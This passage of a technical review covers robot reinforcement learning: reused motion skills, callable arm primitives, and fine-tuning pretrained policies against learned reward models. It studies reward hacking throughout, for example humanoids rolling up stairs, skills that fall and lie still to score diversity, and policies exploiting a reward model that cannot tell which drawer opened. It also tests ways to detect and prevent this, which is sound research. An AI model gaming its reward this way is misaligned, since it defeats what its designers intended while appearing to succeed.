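The same thing happened in nine tasks that combined walking with raising the arms. FB-CPR earned 74% of TD3's return, and about 98% of raters found it more natural. However, people sometimes rated FB-CPR as human-like on tasks they thought it had failed, so a high naturalness score doesn't mean the robot completed the task. FB-CPR also made some unnatural movements, particularly when falling or standing.

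### Walking and dribbling on real robots

Neither Puppeteer nor FB-CPR ran on a real robot in these studies. Two DeepMind projects ran reused skills on real robots, but compared them with hand-designed controllers instead of with reinforcement learning from scratch.

*Imitate and Repurpose* trained one decoder for ANYmal on about 2.5 hours of dog motion and another for the small humanoid OP3 on about 1.5 hours of human motion, then froze both. With the decoder, the reward for walking needed only one term, for matching the commanded velocity, instead of the nine that Rudin and colleagues used. The reward for a second task, dribbling a ball to a moving target, depended only on the distance between the ball and the target.

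The real ANYmal finished every walking trial at all tested speeds without falling. It dribbled accurately with both its front and hind legs, although its decoder had learned mostly from walking and turning. The real OP3 generally walked well but was occasionally unstable. Its dribbling worked only in simulation, because the motion-capture cameras could not locate the ball precisely enough.

The short rewards slightly understate the total effort, because some of the usual penalties had moved to an earlier stage, when the decoders were trained using a reward with several tuned terms. For ANYmal, one term penalised the electric current drawn by the motors, which the researchers found helped suppress rapid vibration. Some of the hardware's protection therefore came from an ordinary penalty, and the frozen decoder carried the effects of that penalty into every new task.

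A KL penalty that kept the high-level policy's commands close to a prior provided more protection. In simulation, a stronger penalty on the walking policy reduced ANYmal's energy use but increased its velocity error, and too strong a penalty made the robot ignore its commands. An engineer still has to choose the penalty's weight, but the researchers used one value for both robots and all the new tasks.

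*Imitate and Repurpose* warns that policies trained without such a prior often move oddly, with high torques and sudden changes of force that can wear out or break a robot. It cites earlier studies for this, and its own hardware tests didn't include a policy trained from scratch. Those tests compared the learned policy on a real ANYmal robot with an existing controller that used model predictive control. The existing controller kept the robot's body steadier, which is unsurprising because steadiness was one of its explicit objectives. The researchers point out that animals also sway as they walk.

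### Robot soccer without human recordings

The second project reused skills that did not come from motion capture. Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained OP3 robots to play one-against-one soccer on a 5 by 4 metre pitch. They first trained two policies in simulation, one for getting up from the floor and one for scoring against an untrained opponent. They distilled both into a single policy, which continued to learn by playing against earlier versions of itself.

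When the team tried to train a player without these two skills, the robot either rolled around on the ground or concentrated on standing upright and never learned to score, depending on the setup. Haarnoja and colleagues describe the rolling as a local optimum, which is probably right, because a player that can walk and score should get much more reward than one that rolls.

The humanoid that rolled up the stairs had a different problem from the soccer player, although their behaviours sound similar. Better exploration might have been enough for the soccer player, but it would not have removed the incentive to roll up the stairs, because rolling earned more reward than Puppeteer's walking. Reusing skills helped in both cases, but only the stairs result is evidence that it can block a rewarding exploit.

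The final soccer agent ran on real robots without further training. Haarnoja and colleagues compared it with the scripted movements available for the OP3 robot, after tuning the script for walking and turning.

| Real OP3 | Scripted | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed (m/s) | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Turning speed (rad/s) | 0.71 | 2.85 |
| Time to get up (s) | 2.52 | 0.93 |
| Ball speed, kicked from standing (m/s) | 2.07 | 2.02 |
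| Ball speed, kicked after a run-up (m/s) | – | 2.77 |

In another test, the robot had ten seconds to get up and score. It scored in 29 of 50 attempts on hardware and 35 of 50 in simulation, and the real robot got up and kicked the ball every time. These are good results for a cheap and fragile robot, but they measure the whole system, not just the effect of reusing skills. During training, the team also used random pushes, varied the simulated physics, and discouraged harmful movements, and it credits the last of these with making the robot's motion safe. The team reports that learning the two skills first improved transfer to the real robot compared with training from scratch, but describes the improvement only as qualitative.

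The final policy could change the soccer skills, whereas Puppeteer's tracker was frozen. It learned movements that its designers would have struggled to script, such as spinning on the corner of one foot. Haarnoja and colleagues used as few pretrained skills as they could so that the policy could discover such movements. The spin is fast and feasible, but the team did not ask people whether it looked natural.

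More recent hardware trials don't necessarily compare reused skills with learning from scratch. In LATENT's tests on a real G1, for example, every version used frozen skills. Safety is one obstacle to a direct comparison, and it is why Escontrela and colleagues kept their leg-vibrating policy in simulation. If teams run from-scratch policies on hardware only after tuning them until they look safe, real-robot comparisons will leave out the worst results. A fair comparison would have to count the excluded policies as failures and report how much tuning each method needed.

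### Separating reuse from motion data

Puppeteer and FB-CPR differed from their baselines in at least two ways. Each had a controller that could serve many tasks, and that controller had learned from recordings of people. A controller can have either of these features without the other.

| | Without recordings | With recordings |
|---|---|---|
| New policy for each task | TD-MPC2 and TD3: high scores, unnatural motion | Adversarial priors and motion tracking: more natural motion |
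| Reused controller | Mixed success, naturalness seldom measured | Puppeteer and FB-CPR: more natural motion, sometimes lower scores |

The studies of Puppeteer and FB-CPR each compare the top-left cell of this table with the bottom-right cell. The other two cells show what each ingredient can do alone.

Recordings can make motion look more natural without any reused controller. Kalaria and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task to follow generated human motion. Raters preferred their method to a competing one about as often as raters in other studies preferred FB-CPR and Puppeteer to their competitors. The results can't be ranked because the robots, tasks and questions differed, but they suggest that recordings could account for most of the preference.

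The fourth cell, reuse without recordings, requires a way to learn skills before there is a task. Researchers often reward diverse behaviour, as *ASE* did alongside its recordings. Tirinzoni and colleagues tried METRA, a leading method of this kind, on their simulated humanoid. In every run, the humanoid learned to fall over and lie still in various positions. These positions counted as different behaviours, so the diversity score was high. This looks like another case of a policy scoring well on a proxy without doing anything useful.

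METRA learned to travel in different directions when the researchers made its diversity reward depend only on the pelvis's velocity. Without recordings to learn from, they had to specify which differences mattered.

They also trained FB-CPR's method without the recordings. The robot learned roughly how to stand up but couldn't stay standing. It reached none of the target poses and earned about a tenth of the best baseline's return on the reward tasks. This is the closest either study comes to changing only the data, and it shows that this reusable controller needed recordings to work at all. The robot had no gait to judge, so the result provides little evidence about naturalness.

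Demonstrations can also come from trained policies instead of people. In a separate test with a simpler two-legged walker, Tirinzoni and colleagues used demonstrations generated by TD3 policies. On 42 new tasks, FB-CPR achieved 71% of the return of policies trained for each task, compared with 19% for the version that learned online without demonstrations. For task performance, the competence of the demonstrations may matter more than whether they come from people.

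### Skills learned from a simple movement reward

Reuse can also work without any examples if the skills have a suitable reward. Zhang, Hua and Ding (2023), in *A Central Motor System Inspired Pre-training Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, trained ten basic skills for each of four simulated robots, using the reward

r = ½ h(z) r_move + ½ r_skill.

Here z is the number of the skill, from 0 to 9. The movement reward, r_move, pays for forward speed and for not falling, and subtracts a cost for effort. Its weight h(z) rises evenly from 0 for the first skill to 1 for the last, so the robot learns skills with different levels of activity. The diversity reward is

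r_skill = log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where q is a network's estimate of the probability that the robot in state s is using skill z, and p is the probability of picking that skill at random. With ten equally likely skills, r_skill is 0 if the network can only guess and about 2.3 if it is certain of the right answer.

After this training, a high-level policy used a sparse reward to learn each new task by sending commands to the skills. The baseline, SAC, learned from scratch with the same sparse reward. Reused skills scored higher than SAC in 15 of 22 combinations of robot and task. The results for the humanoid, the most complex robot, include a version whose skills were trained with the diversity reward alone.

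| Humanoid task | From scratch | Reused skills | Skills without movement reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump gaps | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Reach targets | 0.0 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| Climb stairs | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.2 |
| Jump hurdles | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| Pass under barriers | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Match a target speed | 455.7 | 342.3 | 169.1 |

The last column shows that having two levels didn't help much unless the skills included useful movement. With such skills, and without any recordings, the humanoid made progress on five tasks where SAC had made almost none. The scores varied a lot between runs, especially for jumping over gaps, where the standard deviation was as large as the average.

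SAC was better at matching a target speed on all four robots. That task gives a point whenever the robot is within 0.1 metres per second of the target, so even a robot that moves poorly will sometimes earn a reward and can improve from there. Skills seem to help most when a robot moving at random would almost never succeed, but they can hurt performance when the reward is easy to find and the task requires precision.

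This comparison is also confounded, because the reused skills had trained for an additional 20 million steps with a dense reward for moving forward, while SAC had only the sparse reward. An ordinary policy that first learned to walk and then continued training on the task might have done just as well. Zhang, Hua and Ding did not test this or measure naturalness.

Their results, like those from robot soccer, suggest that reusing skills can help a robot learn difficult tasks without human recordings. Reuse seems less likely to make motion natural without those recordings, because a frozen controller can provide only what it has already learned. If it learned to run with a twisted waist because its first reward didn't account for the waist, the robot would probably twist its waist in later tasks too.

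Reusing skills may improve task performance even when every method has motion recordings. In LATENT's simulated tennis test, ASE, which reuses skills, outperformed an adversarial motion prior. The test counted successful shots, so it doesn't show which method produced more natural movement.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies varied skill reuse and motion data separately while keeping everything else the same. Puppeteer's setup would suit such an experiment because its baseline already uses the same learning algorithm. The most useful addition would be a TD-MPC2 policy that learns each task from scratch but also receives a style reward based on the same 836 motion clips. If raters found it as natural as Puppeteer, the clips would be enough to explain the preference. If it still rolled up the stairs while Puppeteer walked, freezing the tracker would explain part of the difference.

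A second addition would be a version of Puppeteer with the same two levels and the same kind of commands, but with its frozen tracker trained on motion from TD-MPC2's own policies instead of from people. If this version flailed as those policies do, reusing skills would not be enough to make motion natural.

All four versions would need the same total amount of training, including the time spent on the tracker, and the same effort in choosing the weights. Raters would have to judge clips from many runs without knowing their source. To test feasibility too, the researchers would need to simulate a real robot with its actual torque and speed limits and run the sufficiently safe policies on the robot itself.

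## Callable primitives for robot arms

Engineers who work with robot arms often give the policy a short menu of *primitives* instead of a frozen decoder, which takes commands made of many unlabelled numbers. A primitive is a skill with a name and a few parameters, such as "lift" with a height or "push" with a starting point and a displacement. The policy picks a primitive and fills in its parameters, and a controller runs it to the end before the policy decides again. Many primitives are a few lines of hand-written code, so this kind of reuse doesn't need recordings of people.

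### Picking up a cube

*Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning via Parameterized Action Primitives* (Dalal, Pathak and Salakhutdinov, 2021) presents a library of such primitives called RAPS. Its lift primitive takes one number, the distance to raise the hand. The controller adds this to the hand's current height to get a target, then drives the hand toward the target for a fixed number of motor steps. The primitive uses only the robot's own state, so the policy must use camera images to locate objects and choose which primitive to call.

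With a library like this, an arm could pick up a cube in five calls:

1. Shift right 10 cm.
2. Push forward 5 cm.
3. Drop 12 cm, so that the open gripper surrounds the cube.
4. Grasp.
5. Lift 20 cm.

In one test by Dalal and colleagues, the policy made five calls to primitives per attempt, or 500 decisions if it controlled the arm directly.

Random motor steps mostly cancel out. If an untrained policy opens or closes the gripper by a coin toss at every step, its chance of keeping the gripper closed throughout a 50-step lift is about 1 in 10¹⁵. Real jaws move slowly, though, so a brief command to open might not drop the cube. With primitives, one call closes the gripper, and it stays closed during the lift.

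Larger primitives make success even more likely. In *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Behavior Primitives for Diverse Manipulation Tasks* (Nasiriany, Liu and Zhu, 2021), the grasp primitive moves the hand to a chosen point and closes the gripper, so the robot can lift a cube with a grasp followed by a reach. Suppose an untrained policy picks among five primitives at random, one grasp in 50 lands on the cube, and half of all reaches end high enough. The policy will then lift the cube about once in 5 × 50 × 5 × 2 = 2,500 tries, which is often enough to learn from.

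Having fewer decisions also makes it easier to identify which one led to a reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward at the last of 500 steps counts for 0.7% of its value at the first step. RAPS used a factor of 0.8 for its five-call attempts, so a reward at the last call counts for 41% of its value at the first call.

### Early results

Dalal and colleagues trained RAPS policies on three sets of simulated tasks, using camera images and a sparse reward. On the Meta-World benchmark, RAPS solved or made progress on 43 of 50 tasks, while the same algorithm with direct control solved 21. In a simulated kitchen, none of three learning algorithms ever opened a hinged cabinet using direct control, while RAPS opened it in every test. Two methods that learned skills from demonstrations matched RAPS on some easier kitchen tasks but failed on the cabinet.

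The only hardware test used an untrained policy to measure speed. An attempt on a real xArm 6 took 0.51 seconds with primitives and 16.49 seconds with direct control, which needs a decision from the network at every motor step. The test did not show whether a trained policy would succeed on the real arm.

Nasiriany and colleagues built a similar system, MAPLE, and tested it on eight simulated tasks with dense rewards. MAPLE has primitives for reaching, grasping, pushing and opening the gripper, plus a fifth option that makes a single low-level movement. The table gives success rates with and without each kind of action.

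| Task | Low-level movements only | Primitives only | Both (MAPLE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Open a door | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pick and place a can | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Wipe a table | 18% | 42% | 42% |
| Stack two cubes | 38% | 99% | 98% |
| Fit a nut on a peg | 0% | 93% | 99% |
| Put away two objects | 0% | 100% | 91% |
| Insert a peg | 0% | 0% | 100% |

On a real arm, MAPLE succeeded in 93% of 30 stacking trials and 83% of 30 trials of putting objects away, compared with 97% and 93% in simulation. Most failures came from repeated poor grasps or from safety stops when the arm reached a joint limit, so hand-written primitives don't guarantee feasible motion.

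### Two arms, written programs and learned primitives

*Learning to Plan & Schedule with Reinforcement-Learned Bimanual Robot Skills* (Wan, Ramos and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to two arms that have to put bulky objects into a bin. The five primitives are learned skills: one-arm pushing, one-arm rotating, two-arm pushing, two-arm rotating, and two-arm pick-and-place. A scheduler chooses a skill and a target for each arm, so both can work at once. The scheduler learned by imitating successful sequences from a program that had access to hidden information about the task.

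| Method, in simulation | One object | Two objects |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 0% | 0% |
| Same skills, chosen by reinforcement learning | 20.0% | 7.4% |
| Same skills, one at a time | 48.2% | 32.4% |
| Same skills, scheduled for both arms | 51.3% | 38.7% |

The second row shows that a good set of skills doesn't make the high-level problem easy. Even the one-at-a-time version did much better than that row, so most of the improvement came from imitating good sequences. Wan and colleagues ran no hardware trials.

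A language model can also choose which primitives to call. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a small model to write Python programs that call primitives. On a real Franka arm, with 25 trials per task, training raised the model's success rate from 24% to 84% at lifting a cube and from 12% to 76% at stacking. Programs written by human experts succeeded 92% of the time at lifting and 84% at stacking. The primitives were the same in simulation and reality, so only the skill of combining them had to transfer.

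*ROBOCODE* (Peng, Amarsaikhan and Soltani, October 2026) replaced hand-chosen primitives with 32 learned ones. It compresses 16-step pieces of demonstrated motion into weighted mixtures of these primitives, which have no names or separate parameters. It then freezes the primitives and trains a small network for each task to choose the mixture. Across five simulated tasks, it succeeded 75.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for ACT, which predicts the motion directly, and 41.6% for a much larger diffusion policy. All three learned from the same demonstrations, so the gain over ACT did not come from extra motion data. Most of that gain came from one task, standing a peg upright. The paper reports no hardware results.

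### Less need for shaping

Primitives could reduce reward hacking by making sparse rewards learnable, so that designers don't need the rewards for partial progress that encourage looping and hovering. RAPS is the best evidence for this. With direct control, the arm failed to assemble or take apart two pieces in Meta-World even with a dense reward, but RAPS learned both tasks from a sparse one.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a library of pick, place, pull and push skills, each of which learned its parameters from a reward of 1 or 0. The pull skill, for example, receives a reward of 1 if it moves the object at least 5 cm toward the robot, but 0 if it hits any object not involved in the call. The designers still had to anticipate that the skill might move the object far enough while hitting something else.

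RoboCode's results show how a shaped reward can score a less successful policy higher. On a cube-pushing task, RoboCode succeeded 98% of the time and earned an average return of 1.98, while a small diffusion policy succeeded 34% of the time and earned 2.61. The likely reason is that success ends the attempt, so a failing robot has more time to collect partial rewards. These policies learned by imitation, so the reward did not affect their behaviour. Training a policy to maximise this reward could have taught it to delay finishing.

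MAPLE is weaker evidence because it kept the dense reward and added a bonus for aiming near a relevant object:

bonus = 3 × [1 − tanh(max(d − τ, 0))]

In this formula, d is the distance in metres between the chosen point and the nearest relevant object, and τ is a tolerance, normally 3 cm for grasping. A grasp aimed 2 cm away earns the full 3 points, and one aimed 53 cm away earns 1.6. Without this bonus, MAPLE failed at pick-and-place. The robot has little reason to linger near an object for the bonus, because low-level movements and opening the gripper always earn the full amount as well. But the bonus is still a form of reward shaping, and its designer has to know which objects are relevant.

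RAPS's sparse rewards still allow some shortcuts. Dalal and colleagues point out that their kitchen reward checks only where the object ends up, so a policy can push a stove dial to the right setting instead of grasping and turning it. They don't report how often this happened.

### What the primitives exclude

A set of primitives, like a frozen decoder, could block exploits that need motions it leaves out. In most MAPLE tasks, the reach primitive raises the hand to a set height, moves it across and lowers it, so a policy limited to such calls can't thrash the arm around. But the simulated arm that moved the table instead of the block could have done so with an ordinary push aimed at the table.

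A primitive's parameters can be dangerous too. In *Impedance Primitive-augmented Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks*, Berjaoui Tahmaz, Prakash and Kober (2025) chose not to run MAPLE on their real arm because a target at or below the table surface would make the arm press down on it. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, for example, a target 3 cm below the surface produces about 30 newtons.

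Their own system lets the policy choose the stiffness along with the target, gives it a bonus for choosing low stiffness, and adjusts the stiffness during the motion. When they removed the bonus and the adjustment, the policy chose high stiffness to make sure it wiped the table clean. The reward no longer favored gentleness, just as Bora's humanoid was not rewarded for keeping its waist straight. In simulation, the full system used less force than MAPLE and raised wiping success from 42% to 86%, although success at putting objects away fell from 91% to 87%. In 20 hardware trials per task, it succeeded 90% of the time at lifting, 80% at putting objects away and 70% at wiping.

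That is the only one of these studies to measure how hard the robot pressed.

| Study | Real-robot trials | Main measures besides success |
|---|---|---|
| Dalal and colleagues (RAPS) | Speed only | Training time |
| Nasiriany and colleagues (MAPLE) | Two tasks | Consistency of the calls |
| Berjaoui Tahmaz and colleagues | Three tasks | Contact force, in simulation |
| Wan and colleagues | None | Progress and duration |
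| Fu and colleagues | Two tasks after training | Whether the program runs |
| Peng, Amarsaikhan and Soltani | None | Return and steps to success |

None of the six papers counted exploits, measured smoothness or had people rate the motion. The claim that primitives reduce reward hacking is therefore based on reasoning about how they work, with little direct measurement to support it.

### Wrong calls and low-level fallbacks

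A policy can call a sound primitive at the wrong time. *Latent Imagination for Parameterized Action Spaces* (Cilan, Muhacıroğlu and Bekar, 2026) compared methods on simulated games, including a soccer task where the player can kick the ball to a point or shoot at the goal. Several methods learned to shoot from the starting position and almost never scored. This was a failure to learn, since moving closer first would have scored more. The paper's own method avoided it partly by estimating the value of every available primitive at each step, including those it rarely chose.

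A fixed library also can't cover every task. MAPLE never inserted the peg with its named primitives alone, and needed low-level movements for the final contact. But a policy that can use those movements can string them together to do anything a policy trained from scratch could do. MAPLE's primitives therefore make some behaviour easier to find without ruling any out. If a flawed reward function gives the most reward for vibrating the arm, the policy can still learn to do that.

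RAPS has a more limited fallback, which moves the hand toward one chosen point for the whole call. This limits rapid vibration but also makes smooth curves difficult. The policies used the fallback heavily, and without it they could not open the hinged cabinet. Fu and colleagues found the same conflict between control and flexibility in programs written by 12 language models, where higher-level primitives raised success but limited what the programs could express.

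If the primitives are themselves learned, someone still has to design their rewards. Wan and colleagues trained all five skills with

reward = contact + progress to goal + success − energy.

The contact term is largest when the hand is at the object, whether or not the object moves, so the robot could learn to hover there if the other terms were too weak. *Embedded Sim-to-Real Visual Servoing* (2026) likewise used rewards for getting closer and lining up the hand to train two reaching skills, which then ran on a real robot without further training. As with a frozen controller, any exploit in such a skill would carry over to later tasks, but engineers can inspect a few named skills once, before building on them.

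### Where primitives add little

Primitives help less when a task is short and a dense reward already guides the robot through it. In MAPLE's cube-lifting task, low-level movements alone reached 98% success, so primitives could add at most two percentage points. A dense reward isn't always enough, though, because low-level movements alone never opened the door in MAPLE's door-opening task. Some short tasks don't need a dense reward. With a sparse reward and one of RAPS's three algorithms, direct control flipped a light switch in 86% of tests, compared with 67% using primitives.

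In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied why hierarchy helps in four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot. Their hierarchies learned their own low-level behaviour instead of calling hand-written primitives. The researchers also trained an ordinary single-level policy on the experience that a two-level policy had collected. The single-level policy did about as well as the two-level one in three of the four tasks, which suggests that the hierarchy had helped mainly by exploring better.

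If the same is true of robot arms, engineers could use primitives to gather successful attempts and then train an ordinary policy on them. This might let them keep the reward sparse, but the finished policy could again move in any way that increased the reward.

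## Fine-tuning a pretrained arm policy against a reward

Engineers can also reuse behaviour by starting from a policy that already completes the task some of the time. People demonstrate the task, often by steering the arm remotely, and a network learns to copy them. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the network to increase its reward. A frozen decoder or a menu of primitives can permanently block some motions, but demonstrations only make some behaviour much more likely at the start, and fine-tuning can change that.

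### Pretrained policies

A *diffusion policy* starts from random numbers and removes the noise in several steps until a short sequence of actions remains. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) also takes an instruction in words, and combines a large network trained on images and text with a module that outputs actions. The VLA used in *RL Token* (2026) takes up to four camera images, an instruction and the robot's state, and outputs 50 actions, enough for one second of movement. Such models learn from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

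Because pretrained policies sometimes succeed, a sparse reward can be enough to improve them. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) gives a reward of 1 or 0 after each attempt. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) rewards a policy when a cup reaches a height of 20 cm or a light bulb has made a full turn, and adds small penalties for joint speed and abrupt actions. Because the cup reward depends only on height, a policy could also earn it by holding the cup upside down.

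*SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) showed that the success of reinforcement learning depends heavily on the starting policy. Across five simulated tasks, a VLA trained without demonstrations of the tasks never succeeded, before or after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the average success rate from 7.3% to 25.4% when the VLA had first been trained on 100 demonstrations per task, and from 28.2% to 50.4% with 1,000.

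### Judging success from camera images

On a real arm, a person or a program has to judge success, usually from camera images. Reward code written by a language model doesn't solve this, because it normally needs object positions as input.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model that scores a video of a whole attempt from 1 to 5, based on the instruction the robot was given. Robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so the researchers created failures by pairing videos with the wrong instructions or cutting them short. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that estimates, frame by frame, how far the task has progressed and how likely it is to be complete. The model was trained on over a million recordings, including failed attempts, partly by predicting which of two recordings showed the task done better.

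Lee and colleagues tested reward models of varying accuracy on three simulated tasks. A model's accuracy on unseen attempts correlated at 0.83 with the performance of policies trained on it. However, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward can improve a policy without measuring progress accurately, and that an accurate measure of progress may still be a poor training reward.

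*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward that was useful despite being inaccurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the progress model came within 0.2 of the label only 51% of the time. It still improved a simulated policy more than the paper's other two image-based rewards did. Some of the errors may be in the labels, which assume that later frames of a video always show more progress.

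### How fine-tuning changes the mix of behaviours

Engineers often add a KL penalty to keep the fine-tuned policy, π, close to the pretrained one, π₀. Training then maximises

E_π[r(τ)] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where τ is one complete attempt, r(τ) is its reward and β sets the cost of changing the policy. The KL term is the average of log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) over the new policy's attempts.

The best solution has a simple form. Define

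π*(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) over all possible attempts, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(τ) = β log(π*(τ)/π₀(τ)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. Training therefore multiplies each attempt's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. (This is exact if the policy can produce any mixture of attempts. A real network can only approximate it.)

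Suppose a robot succeeds in 15% of attempts, acts on the wrong object in 15%, and fails in some other way in 70%. A reward model gives these outcomes rewards of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1.

| | Success | Wrong object | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| β = 0.5 | 31% | 25% | 44% |
| β = 0.2 | 54% | 33% | 13% |
| β = 0.1 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| β = 0.05 | 88% | 12% | 0% |

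Success scores highest, but wrong-object failures also become more common at first because both replace low-scoring failures. Wrong-object failures decline only when β is small enough for success to replace them too. If the reward model gave 0.6 to success and 0.7 to wrong-object failures, the first two columns would swap, and success would rise to 33% before falling to 12%, below its starting level.

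When β is large, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts (0.265 in this example), even if success scores higher.

The formula also shows how much a pretrained policy protects against reward hacking. A behaviour that starts with zero probability stays at zero, but a rare one can become common. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 attempts and earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0, its probability rises to 69% when β is 0.1.

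### The wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, found this pattern in a simulated arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further.

The starting diffusion policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The team fine-tuned it with PPO for 5,040 attempts per run. The reward was the probability of success that Robometer estimated at the end of each attempt. In control runs, the reward was true completion, the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The team then tested each policy on the same 512 starting conditions.

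| Reward | Runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both outcomes rose in all five Robometer runs. The control runs differed only in their reward, so the reward caused the extra wrong-object failures. The team repeated the comparison with three more runs per reward. Across all eight pairs, the rate of wrong-object failures was 8.3 points higher with Robometer than with true completion as the reward, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 12.

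These figures leave out attempts that opened both drawers. The share of all attempts that opened the upper drawer rose by 15.7 percentage points with Robometer and by 5.0 with true completion.

Wrong-object failures increased because Robometer scored them almost as high as successes. On the starting policy's attempts, successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a second policy, which had already trained on learned rewards, and compared its attempts before and after. Among attempts that had failed in some other way before fine-tuning, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

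### Why the accuracy check missed it

An engineer would normally check whether a reward model gives successes higher scores than failures. Robometer passes this check on the starting policy's attempts, because a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure 85.0% of the time. But it outscores a wrong-object failure only 53.9% of the time, barely better than chance, and any other failure 91.4% of the time. Only 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong drawer, so the overall figure is

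0.17 × 53.9% + 0.83 × 91.4% = 85.0%.

If Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been 76%.

Luo and colleagues then rescored stored images with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, the scores fell to about 0.01. When it was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that had opened the top one (0.75 against 0.60). The score therefore depended on whether a drawer opened, but not on whether it was the right one. Robometer's training included recordings paired with instructions for other tasks, and Luo and colleagues recommend adding recordings of the same action on another object in the scene.

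The 0.83 correlation that Lee and colleagues found is consistent with this result. They compared how well policies did the task, and success also improved on the drawer task. Neither accuracy nor success rate measures what the robot does when it fails.

### Predicting the failure before training

The formula needs only the starting policy's attempts, so an engineer can apply it before fine-tuning:

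1. Run the starting policy, usually for a few hundred attempts.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace.

Luo and colleagues tested this on a task in which the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it usually did so instead of stacking the target. Fine-tuning would therefore make wrong-object failures more common if they scored higher than successes.

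When the decoy cube was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. Before training, the team therefore predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase if the decoy was in that position. Training on Robometer's scores raised them from 20% to 69% of attempts, while training on true success eliminated them. When the cubes swapped places, the team predicted no increase, and wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero. They also fell to zero, as predicted, when training mixed the near-red decoy with a blue one.

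The team's predictions from the check were correct in all nine of its fine-tuning studies, and the team made seven of those predictions before training. But the check can only catch a failure that someone has thought of and labeled, so a check for wrong drawers would not catch a policy that learned to slam the right drawer.

### Re-rendering the images

Luo and colleagues also changed the images that Robometer scored. After each simulated attempt, they restored the recorded scene at eight moments, returned every object the instruction did not mention to its original place, and rendered the images again. If the robot had opened the upper drawer, the new images showed it closed, so the attempt no longer looked like progress.

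On the starting policy's attempts, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, but lowered the average score of successes only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the new scores raised the success rate by 14.1 points and the wrong-object failure rate by 1.9 points, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where wrong-object stacks had reached 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

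Rendering the images again without moving the objects back did not help. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unmentioned object had moved more than 1 mm, did not help either. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes on the drawer task, the arm had nudged another drawer that far, so nearly all of them would get no reward under this rule. Success fell from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts.

Re-rendering works without labels, but it requires a list of the objects in the instruction and a simulator that can restore the scene. It could also hide necessary work, such as moving a box that blocks the drawer.

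The team then ran the policies, without further training, on a real Franka Research 3 arm with a cabinet that matched the simulated one. Each row below covers 120 trials.

| Reward used in simulation | Success on the real arm | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with re-rendered images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

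Each trained row combines three policies, each tested in 40 trials. Each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in 9 to 11 trials, and each of the other six did so in 3 to 6. The wrong-drawer rate was 14.2 points higher for Robometer than for true completion, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25, so the bad behaviour clearly transferred to hardware. The evidence that success improved after Robometer training is weaker, because the interval for that change includes zero.

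### Freezing the pretrained policy

Luo and colleagues also trained a version in which the diffusion policy stayed frozen. A small selector chose one of 24 fixed noise sequences for the policy to turn into actions, much as a high-level policy sends commands to a frozen decoder. Each row combines 224 test attempts from five drawer runs with the same reward.

| | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
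| Random choice of sequence | 19% | 18% |
| Selector trained on Robometer | 7% | 83% |
| Selector trained on true completion | 77% | 4% |

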